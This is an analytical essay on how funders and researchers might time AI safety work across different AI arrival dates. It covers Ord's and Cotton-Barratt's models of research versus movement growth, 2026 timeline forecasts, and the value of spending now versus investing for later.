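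A funder that gives the 30-year horizon a probability above about 25% should prefer the students to the engineers. This threshold is based on the assumption that a researcher-year is equally valuable under both horizons, which contradicts the argument for hedging against early arrival.

### How well early research aged

MIRI placed the best-documented bet on early AI safety research. MIRI (2024) recalls in a strategy update that it focused on building communities from about 2006 to 2012. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and understand a world that includes it. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme.

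The 2017 programme sought an alternative to gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which today's neural networks learn, as a basis for AI that people could align. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether his team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Wu's model deals with the same difficulty of telling a hard problem from a flawed approach. Nearsightedness is probably not the main explanation here, because neural networks were already producing the leading results in AI by 2017, and MIRI could see this when it chose to look for something else.

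Agent foundations is a better example. Much of the early work dealt with an AI whose decision procedure was separate from its knowledge of the world, while a large language model mixes both in one network. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on alignment, an early contributor saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems now in development. They had found the main result of a paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and still loved the subject as mathematics. Others defended agent foundations, saying that hardly anyone had seriously tried to find a theory of intelligence as simple as Newton's laws, and that such theories seem impossible until someone finds them. The work may still prove useful, but it seems to have kept little of its value as preparation for the AI of the 2020s.

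Some early research remained useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Training on human judgements later became a standard step in making chatbots. MIRI's new programme dates from the same year but didn't last, so the difference can't be explained by how early the work was done. The OpenAI and DeepMind method probably lasted partly because it built on neural networks. It is unclear whether it reduced the risk, since it also made chatbots much more useful. One participant in the same 2026 discussion complained that the alignment community had advanced AI's capabilities far more than its safety.

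Technical researchers can see further ahead now. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024 with people in the field. Many expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some modifications, while a handful thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. If the larger group is right, researchers can already experiment on early versions of the systems they worry about.

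Policy work may still be badly nearsighted. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) points out that large language models didn't exist nine years earlier. He expects that by 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, China may have pulled ahead in chips, and voters angry about unemployment may have changed which laws can pass. A rule designed for today's companies could be useless by then, even if today's technical research still applies.

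MIRI's experience also makes serial depth look more important than Ord thought. Soares lost hope partly because the work was too slow for the time he thought remained. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time without government action. If alignment needs decades of theory, advice to leave most specific research until later could do real harm. A reader of the update replied that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, so the slow progress was weak evidence that the problem would take too long. If so, more recruiting in the 2000s and 2010s might have helped the theory as well.

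### How far a movement can grow

Ord's hundred hours was a guess about growth, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, offered a way to calculate such a figure. He assumes that new members bring in others, so that gaining a few people early moves the movement's whole growth curve forward in time. If each future size arrives *a* days sooner, every later member contributes *a* extra days of work. The total gain is:

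extra work = (eventual size − current size) × *a*

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Recruiting ten extra members moves its growth forward by a day, which adds 90,000 days of work in total, or about 250 years. That is 25 years for each extra member. If the movement will stop at 20,000, each extra member adds only about 2.5 years, and if it will reach ten million, about 2,500. Whether recruiting looks very good or mediocre therefore depends on the movement's eventual size, which nobody knows.

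If there is a deadline, the formula uses the movement's size at that point instead of its eventual size, because members who would have joined after the danger arrives no longer count. If the movement keeps gaining 10 people a day and the danger comes in five years, it will have gained about 18,000 members by then. Each extra recruit is worth five years of work, which is exactly how long that recruit personally works before the deadline.

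For AI safety, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work, and estimates technical growth at 21% a year. If existing staff drove all that growth, one extra researcher would make the technical field reach each later size about three days sooner. This would add 8 researcher-years over the next five years, including the recruit's own 5. Over 30 years it would add about 1,600, but only if the field grew to more than 180,000 technical researchers. If growth stopped at 5,000 researchers, it would add about 38 researcher-years.

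Even the figure of 8 is probably too high, because the growth also has outside causes. The number of non-technical staff began to rise faster around 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and recruiters weren't responsible for much of that increase. Cotton-Barratt warned that when events outside a movement drive its growth, an extra member today may matter much less in the long run.

In 2014, though, the field had a lot of room to grow, as Ord said. The *Growth Analysis* originally estimated that the field had around 50 technical staff in 2015. One reader who was there at the time guessed at most 30, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 to 600 would be twentyfold in ten years, although nobody has established how much of the increase came from deliberate recruiting.

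Growth can also harm a movement. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had left out how much harder it is to communicate and coordinate in a larger movement. Some people are also much better placed than others to work on a given problem, so a movement might do best with nearly all of the well-placed people and few others. For some problems, that means staying small. Ord also worried that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

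Growth that annoys people can be especially harmful. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 that gains 10 people a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 new members but permanently puts off 1% of possible supporters. That 1% is only 100 people at the movement's present size, but 10,000 at its full size. If the count includes the twenty years after the movement stops growing, the stunt destroys more than twice as much work as it creates. A funder who expects the danger within five years would care much less about this loss, and so would be more tempted by careless publicity.

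Cotton-Barratt thought that direct work on existential risk might itself be one of the best ways to attract people. Global health already had proven ways of helping, but a shortage of credible projects was holding back interest in existential risk. He even suggested choosing work that showed people how they could help over work with a larger immediate effect. A commenter on Ord's essay had argued more bluntly in 2014 that doing interesting research attracts researchers, while talking about doing research attracts people who like to talk.

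### Comparing research now with researchers later

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and field-building organisation, used explicit models to compare training students with paying researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. The paper's models multiply each participant's expected years of research by ability, relevance and other factors, then subtract what the participant would have done without the programme.

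They also discount research by 20% for each year that passes before someone does it. The table gives quality-adjusted research years per million dollars, before and after adjusting for this discount, lower productivity early in a career, and people leaving AI.

| Programme | Before the adjustments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 |
| Student group at a leading university | 2,800 | 140 |
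| Summer course in machine learning safety | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 340 | 4.7 |

The losses range from about twentyfold for the student group, which includes PhD students who will soon do research, to about seventyfold for the high-school fellowship. By comparison, paying an excellent scientist to work on safety for one year yields 170 per million dollars, and supporting an excellent PhD student for five years yields 35.

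The 20% discount goes in the opposite direction from Ord's nearsightedness. For a student who will finish a PhD in eight years, the discount implies that about six years of research at that point would match one year now. On the curve in the worked example, just over half a year would be enough. The two estimates differ by a factor of eleven, before accounting for the student's ability.

The main argument for the discount is that new subfields often grow exponentially. According to the post, if research on the inner workings of neural networks had begun a year earlier, that field might now have 20% more researchers. This is Ord's growth effect, achieved through research. It is a much stronger reason to value the founding work in a new subfield than to value another year of work in one that already has hundreds of people. The post also mentions short timelines as a reason for an even higher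 discount, and notes that others think the best safety research must wait for more advanced AI.

The stipends' twofold advantage over the scientist does not prove that recruiting beats research, because most of the inputs were first-pass guesses. The comparison also assumes a scientist with ten times average ability who works on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. Reasonable disagreement about which topics are relevant could change a programme's result a thousandfold.

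More recent evidence is mostly opinion. In January 2026 an Effective Altruism Forum moderator reopened Ord's essay for discussion and asked whether the community should have put more into growth over the past decade and less into research. One respondent who leaned towards growth thought the community still lacked the talent and power it needed, and that other projects had repeatedly drawn people and money away from successful growth efforts.

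### When arrival may be only years away

By Ord's original schedule, the decade for extra meta-level work ended in 2024. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, his median date for transformative AI is 2038. By this he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. With 12 years to go, research done now is worth 0.4 in the worked example, compared with 15 for recruiting the two engineers and 22 for recruiting the four students. Recruiting the students is still worth the most if they wouldn't have joined anyway, but it is now worth about 50 times as much as research, down from more than 400 times.

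The median is a poor summary of Ord's view, though, because his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. In one of his examples, a book takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI arrives by then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. But AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

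In the first reply below the forum version of *Broad Timelines*, a commenter argues that most people should focus on early arrival, giving a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter also thinks that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. With these probabilities, a five-year project loses half its value instead of a fifth, which is a serious loss but wouldn't rule out a project that was otherwise three times as good as the alternatives.

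So a shorter horizon affects which meta-level work is worth funding more than it affects the choice between meta-level and object-level work. Someone who expects the danger within five years should hire people who already have the skills and avoid programmes for high-school students. Someone with Ord's beliefs should do both kinds of recruiting and research at the same time, rather than one after the other. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, yet still wanted governments to start on institutions and treaties that could take many years.

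Course setting loses the least value when time is short. It has also become more valuable as the field has grown, because in 2014 there was little money to redirect. Listed AI safety giving is expected to total $1.85 billion in 2026, so an analysis that made it 1% more effective would be worth about $18 million within that year.

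## Weighing early against late arrival of AI

Advanced AI could arrive in 2028 or in 2050, and the two dates often call for different safety work this year. In his 2015 report on allocating risk mitigation across time, Cotton-Barratt argued that early arrival may deserve a larger share of a funder's money than its probability alone would justify.

He compared two scenarios. In AI-soon, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and in AI-later it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He left out arrival after more than 70 years because present work probably matters less then. He drew the line at 20 years because he thought the best strategies start to differ around there, and he invited readers to move it.

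### Why an unlikely scenario can deserve more work

If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, and for less time. With diminishing returns, each extra unit of work does more good in that case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives after the world has done 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, and a 90% chance that it arrives after 20,000. If returns are logarithmic, one more researcher-year does 20 times as much good if AI arrives early. Weighted by probability, the relative values are 0.1 × 20 = 2 for early arrival and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for late arrival. Work aimed at early arrival is therefore more than twice as valuable, although early arrival is only one-ninth as likely.

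Future researchers can't make up the shortfall either. Many people who are still at school could prepare for AI that arrives in 2060, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in a few years. Unforeseen events or an earlier catastrophe will also ruin some preparations for late arrival. Nearsightedness adds to the case for AI-soon, since researchers have a better idea of what would help if AI arrives early. However, late arrival leaves time for recruiting and other work that multiplies later effort.

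For AI-soon, Cotton-Barratt favoured object-level work, such as finding a way to give an AI system human values. Researchers might have to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem only for that kind. When a reader asked for examples, he suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, working on containment, and collecting good data on human values, though he admitted that all of these could prove useless. For AI-later, he suggested encouraging people to consider careers in AI safety. He leaned towards separate efforts for the two scenarios over a single strategy for both.

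Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would get the balance right without a model. They like problems that are close and concrete, which could lead them to do too much for AI-soon. But they also fear looking foolish, and someone who rationally puts a 1% chance on early arrival and spends 20 years preparing for it will, 99 times in 100, seem to have wasted those years. He thought the fear of embarrassment was probably stronger. He also saw some danger in doing too much for AI-soon, because a large and confident effort could discredit the whole field if AI didn't arrive soon.

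### The direct value of extra work

Let *S* be the safety problem in AI-soon and *L* the safety problem in AI-later. For either problem *X*:

- *p*(*X*) is the probability that humanity will face *X*.
- *m*(*X*) is the probability that one extra unit of work solves *X*.
- *v*(*X*) is the expected value of that unit, which is *p*(*X*) × *m*(*X*).
- *r*(*X*) is the total work that *X* will receive before people need the solution, in worlds where they do face *X*. It counts well-aimed work at full weight and badly aimed work at less.
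- *n*(*X*) is how relevant a unit of work done now is, compared with one done when AI has nearly arrived.

Under logarithmic returns, *m*(*X*) is proportional to *n*(*X*)/*r*(*X*). Dividing the value for AI-soon by the value for AI-later gives the direct-value model:

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

A result above 1 favours AI-soon. The resources ratio has *L* on top because more total work makes each extra unit less valuable.

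The model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe this, so he built another model that assumes the opposite extreme.

### When work attracts more work

In the growth model, *h*(*X*), the total work done so far on a problem *X*, grows exponentially because existing work draws in new people. If the total is 100 researcher-years, one more raises it by 1%. Later growth is proportional to the total, so it is still 1% higher when it would have reached 10,000, and the one extra researcher-year has added 100.

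A 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success at any total, if returns are logarithmic. The arrival date therefore drops out, along with *r*:

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)]

The *n* terms are gone as well, because this model counts only the later work that a unit attracts.

This model assumes that attention to a problem comes mostly from attention it has already received, and that growth never levels off before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions were probably unrealistic and biased towards AI-later, where work has decades to attract more work. He also assumed that work on one scenario doesn't stimulate work on the other, and wasn't sure which scenario that assumption favoured. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

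### What FHI researchers estimated

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from researchers at FHI. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after a discussion. The other three ratios have five estimates each, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*), probability of facing each problem | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*), relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
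| *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*), total work by the time AI arrives | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*), work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

A probability ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI arrives within 70 years, there is an 18% chance that it arrives in the first 20.

With the median values, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on AI-soon is about three times as valuable as extra work on AI-later. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on AI-later is about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on AI-soon.

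The estimates of the individual inputs are so wide that the result can favour either early or late arrival. With every input at its lowest value, the direct-value model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which favours AI-later by a factor of eight. With every input at its highest, it gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or 153. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17.

Few people would hold the extreme view on every ratio. With the probability ratio fixed at 0.22, 19 of the 25 ways to combine the estimates of relevance and total work favour AI-soon. In the growth model, two of the five estimates favour it. So the direct-value result doesn't depend on one odd estimate, but all the estimates came from colleagues at a single institute, who probably shared many assumptions.

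Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on one scenario is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good project for one is often better than a typical project for the other. He thought work on AI-later was useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and that people should design it with that in mind. He found only weak support for shifting effort towards AI-soon. He also wanted people to put more work into estimating the inputs, since replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the answer.

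### Averages, ratios and the terms left out

Someone who is unsure about the inputs has to average the value of each option before dividing one by the other. Suppose two views are equally plausible. On one, a unit of work is worth 10 if it is aimed at AI-soon and 1 if it is aimed at AI-later. On the other, the values are reversed. Each option then has an expected value of 5.5, so they are equally good. Averaging the ratios instead would make each option seem about five times better than the other, because the ratio is either 10 or 0.1 whichever option is divided by the other, and the average of those is about 5.

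Estimates of total work need similar care. Suppose AI-later will receive 10,000 researcher-years, and AI-soon is equally likely to receive 100 or 10,000. An extra researcher-year on AI-soon then does about 50 times as much good in expectation, because its value depends on 1/*r*, which averages about 1/198 for AI-soon and is 1/10,000 for AI-later. Most of the expected value comes from the possibility that hardly anyone works on the problem. Comparing the average totals, 5,050 and 10,000, would give a factor of only about two. Cotton-Barratt pointed out both issues, but his headline results multiply medians, which doesn't fully deal with either.

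In an appendix he extended the models to any two existential risks, which added two terms. One is a constant, *c*, that accounts for how widely the plausible difficulty of each problem ranges. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, *c* changes the answer by only a factor of two, so he left it out of the simple version.

The other term, which appears only in the growth model, is the ratio of the rates at which work on the two problems grows. He expected this ratio to be close to 1. It's hard to see why the model should include it, because a boost that stays at 1% of the total is worth the same however fast the total grows.

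### How much depends on logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt ended by warning that a different assumption about returns could substantially change his conclusions. The table tests this by keeping the FHI medians and varying only η, the exponent that sets how fast returns diminish (η = 1 gives logarithmic returns). When η is not 1, the total work done by the time AI arrives matters again in the growth model, because the value of a 1% boost then depends on the size of that total.

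| η | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no diminishing returns) | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.375 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 2.1 |

The direct-value model favours AI-soon only when η is above about 0.48. Open Philanthropy's 2021 figure for GiveWell, 0.375, is below that. Returns to research on a problem of unknown difficulty may well diminish faster than returns to the known treatments GiveWell's charities deliver, but nobody has measured η for AI safety.

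The true curve might also not be smooth. Suppose a solution needs at least 2,000 researcher-years, and AI-soon will receive only 1,000. An extra year of work on AI-soon then achieves nothing, however neglected the problem is. People who think alignment requires decades of theory, with each step depending on the last, believe something like this. Extra work on AI-later could also achieve very little, if governments and companies are almost certain to have solved the problem by 2060 without it. The models apply best to someone who thinks success is uncertain in both scenarios.

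### The same models with forecasts from 2026

The illustrative calculation below keeps Cotton-Barratt's calendar dates, so "soon" means by the end of 2035 and "later" means the following 50 years. More than half of the original "soon" window has passed.

Recent forecasts differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives in 2039 or earlier and a 50% chance that it arrives in 2050 or earlier. Interpolating between those figures gives about a 14% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 and 57% over the next 50 years, a ratio of 0.25. That ratio is almost the same as the FHI median in 2015, although the window is now much shorter.

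The panel's forecast may have been too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

At the other extreme, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. It relies most on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI itself causing most of the acceleration. In the group's August forecast, Halstead had given an 80% chance that a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, would be reached by January 2035. For the November forecast, the table assumes a 90% chance of "soon" and a 10%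 chance of "later".

Ord's forecast, with its median of 2038, works out at roughly 40% for each period.

| Source of the probabilities | *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) | Direct-value model | Growth model | Growth model, if most past work suits AI-soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI median, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Ord | 1 | 15 | 3 | 0.33 |
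| Lifland and colleagues | 9 | 135 | 27 | 3 |

These forecasts are for different levels of AI, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In every column but the last, the table uses the 2015 medians for everything except probability. The figure of 10 for total work is still reasonable. If donors have spent $3 billion on AI safety so far and keep giving $1.85 billion a year, the total by the end of 2055 would be about five times the total by the end of 2031. If giving grew by 10% a year, the ratio would be about 19.

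The ratio of past work has probably changed more. In 2015 the median researcher thought that AI-later had received three times as much work as AI-soon. Many safety researchers now study large language models, which are more likely to resemble the AI of 2030 than the AI of 2060. The last column assumes that AI-soon has received three times as much work as AI-later. The growth model then favours AI-later on every forecast except the one by Lifland and colleagues.

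Neither model accounts for how long work takes to produce results. Suppose a foundation makes a grant today and gets results in 18 months. If AI arrives in 2027, those results will come too late to help, whatever value the formula gives the grant. Someone who accepts the November forecast should therefore divide the period before 2035 much more finely and count only work that could finish in time.

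### Whether the future is worth the same in each scenario

The 2015 models treat averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, a philosopher who founded Giving What We Can with Ord, questioned this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. They asked how valuable work could be if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is.

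In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops advanced AI first, in a world with little regulation and no binding international agreements on it. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have taken the lead, and society has had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China is as likely as the United States to lead. AI probably improves faster after automation in the 2027 scenario, which leaves institutions less time to react.

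Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. They estimate that future's value by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on success at the earlier steps. On their scale, 1 is the best achievable future and 0 is a future after AI takeover.

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
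| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future without takeover** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

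(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. This would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on her figures from 1.9 times to 1.75.)

They define extreme concentration of power as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor estimates an 85% chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She estimates a 10% chance that China gains that advantage, and about a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does. Together these give about a 24% chance of extreme concentration, and the 76% in the table is the chance of avoiding it. For 2045, she estimates a lower risk of an American coup, but a decisive Chinese advantage is five times as likely as in 2027.

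Reflection could fail because people fix their values permanently before thinking them through, and compromise could fail because groups with different values threaten one another instead of trading. MacAskill's totals are so low mainly because he gives some weight to a standard for good enough values that few people would meet.

MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates of the value of the future differ by a factor of three to five, but only the ratios between dates affect the choice. On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Agreement between two collaborators is weak evidence that the later date is better. They also describe the note as rough, and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

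The factor would also do little to settle the 2015 comparison. Both 2027 and 2035 fall within the original AI-soon window, and 2045 falls within AI-later. Including the value of the future would multiply the direct-value result by between 1.0 and 1.9, depending on the author and the early date, but the FHI estimates already ranged from 0.12 to 153.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

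Forethought gives different advice to people who can do direct work and people who have money. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who want to prevent takeover and can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival. If AI comes by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and they may be able to reduce the risk enough to more than make up for the lower value of the future in that case.

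Funders should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because new organisations have no time to hire and train people. With more time, these organisations can expand gradually. If AI also improves more slowly after it reaches human level, funders may be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can still control. However, governments and other donors will probably be doing more by 2035, leaving fewer excellent opportunities.

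The decision still depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by 1 point in the 2035 scenario. On Taylor's figures, work aimed at the 2027 scenario is better unless the 2035 scenario is more than about 1.6 times as likely. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 1.3 times.

Now suppose a funder can achieve only half as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. It should aim at 2027 only if that scenario is at least 2.6 times as likely as the 2035 one on Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times on MacAskill's. If these were the only two possibilities, 2027 would need a probability of at least 72% or 76%, respectively. Lifland and colleagues expect that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A funder who agrees with them might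 find the choice close.

Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045 for work that would improve the future even if takeover never happens, such as preventing coups. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely if society has longer to prepare. They aren't sure whether late arrival also makes the future easier to improve. Safety advocates now have close ties to the leading companies, and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

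### Broad timelines and the case for preparing early

In *Broad Timelines*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2026, Ord argued that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines, because informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and many are themselves very uncertain. His main example was Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting AI early. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for AI matching top human experts at almost every cognitive task was 2030, but he also saw a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

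Ord wanted governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. He thought people already working on AI risk were preparing for it heavily, and might even be betting on it. If they were, late arrival would now be the more neglected scenario in that community, the reverse of what Cotton-Barratt suspected in 2015. Ord also shared Cotton-Barratt's worry about credibility, and advised people who take late arrival seriously to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI took longer.

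His example was soon out of date. In August, Kokotajlo had put only a 50% chance on the automation of AI research before 2029, but by November he was one of the forecasters who expected it in 2027. A funder making three-year grants can expect several more revisions of this size, in either direction, before the grants end.

The commenter who replied to Ord that most people should focus on early arrival gave several reasons besides its probability. The commenter argued that less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work better. Early arrival is also riskier, so there is more risk to remove, and people tend to think more clearly about near events. The most distinctive claim was that work aimed at early arrival is more useful if AI arrives late than work aimed at late arrival is if AI arrives early.

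Cotton-Barratt's models leave out this kind of transfer, which could reverse their answer. In the growth model, AI-soon work is worth 0.66 units in its own scenario for every 1 unit that AI-later work is worth in its own. Suppose that AI-soon work does half as much good in the late scenario as work designed for it, while AI-later work does a tenth as much good in the early scenario as work designed for that one. Aiming at AI-soon is then worth 0.66 + 0.5 = 1.16, and aiming at AI-later is worth 1 + 0.066, or about 1.07. If the one-tenth figure is held fixed, aiming at AI-soon is better whenever that work does more than about 41% as much good in the late scenario as AI-later work does.

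Whether work for early arrival keeps that much of its value if AI arrives late depends on the kind of work. Taylor and MacAskill agree that direct work for early arrival builds a research community that can move on to other problems. But a detailed plan for today's companies may be useless in 2045, and some projects for late arrival need to begin now. They give the example of building up AI safety research in China, which would take many years and matter most if China took the lead.

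Another reader doubted that preparing for early arrival does little harm if AI comes late. They thought Anthropic and other companies had used the prospect of early AI to justify building frontier systems, which advanced AI capabilities. A different commenter complained that the field put too much effort into solving alignment and too little into delaying AI, even though alignment is less likely to be solved in time if AI comes early.

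In his interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected general advice to take on only projects that produce results within a year or two. He wanted people to specialise in different arrival dates, so that the field covers the whole range. Some projects make sense only on one view of when AI will arrive. He saw no point in starting a European alternative to the leading American AI projects if transformative AI is two years away, but he thought this could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

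## Choosing how much of a fund to spend each year

The FHI models compare one extra unit of work with another. A foundation can use them to choose its next grant, but not to divide $10 million between this year and the next twenty. The value of a dollar spent this year depends partly on how much the foundation will spend later, so it needs a spending schedule for the whole period. Several later authors tried to work one out.

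### What a foundation gains and loses by waiting

Suppose a foundation can spend a dollar on safety research today, or invest it at 7% and spend the proceeds in a year, when better knowledge will make research 5% more useful. If AI certainly won't arrive during that year, waiting does 1.07 × 1.05, or about 1.12, times as much good as spending now. A 10% chance that AI arrives during the year and makes the money useless reduces the expected advantage of waiting to about 1%, and at a 15% chance, spending now is better.

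This leaves out Cotton-Barratt's point that each unit of work does more good if AI arrives early. Suppose total safety work will be five times as large if AI arrives late. With logarithmic returns and a 10% chance of arrival this year, a dollar spent now is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, compared with 1.01 for the invested dollar.

That comparison covers only the next dollar. A foundation that spent its whole fund this year would soon run out of people to hire. The mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928 how to spread spending over time, and economists still start from his model. If each year's spending does its good in that year, then:

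best spending rate = *r* − (*r* − *δ*) / *η*

Here *r* is the return on investments, *δ* is the chance each year that the opportunity to do good disappears, and *η* sets how fast the benefit of additional spending within a year diminishes. The table assumes that *r* is 5%.

| Chance each year that the opportunity ends | *η* = 0.5 | *η* = 1 (logarithmic) | *η* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Always wait | 2% | 3.5% |
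| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 35% | 20% | 12.5% |

With logarithmic returns, the best share of the fund to spend each year equals the annual chance that the opportunity ends. If returns diminish more slowly and the danger is remote, the funder does best by always waiting another year, so the money is never spent. That result is absurd as a plan, which is a reason to be cautious about the formula.

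Ramsey's model fits food aid better than safety research, which accumulates until AI arrives. The chance of arrival also changes from year to year.

### The case for patient philanthropy

Patient philanthropy means investing money now to give more away much later, perhaps after decades or centuries. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* gives the basic argument for taking this approach to donations to the global poor. The post compares real returns on shares, about 5.2% a year over the past 125 years, with income growth of 2.62% a year for the poorest tenth of the world. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a donor who waited 35 years at those rates would do about 2.4 times as much good as one who gave immediately. A 1% chance each year of losing the money lowers that to about 1.7 times.

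Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that recipients could invest a donation themselves. This is a good objection to saving on behalf of poor people who would rather have the money today. It is weaker for existential risk, because the people who would benefit later can't choose now whether to spend or invest the money.

The economist Philip Trammell added another reason to wait, which is that other funders are impatient. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) studies funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest cases, impatient funders pay for everything early on and patient funders pay for everything later.

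An example with two periods shows why. An impatient foundation has $70 million and a patient one has $30 million. Invested money doubles between the periods, and returns to total spending in each period are logarithmic. The patient foundation weights both periods equally, while the impatient one gives the later period a quarter of the weight it gives the earlier one. If the impatient foundation controlled all $100 million, it would spend $80 million now and invest $20 million, which would provide $40 million later.

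If the patient foundation spends half of its money now, the impatient foundation responds by spending only $65 million, which brings the total to the $80 million it wanted. Together they have $20 million left to invest, so the later period still gets $40 million, the same as if the patient foundation had given all its money to the impatient one.

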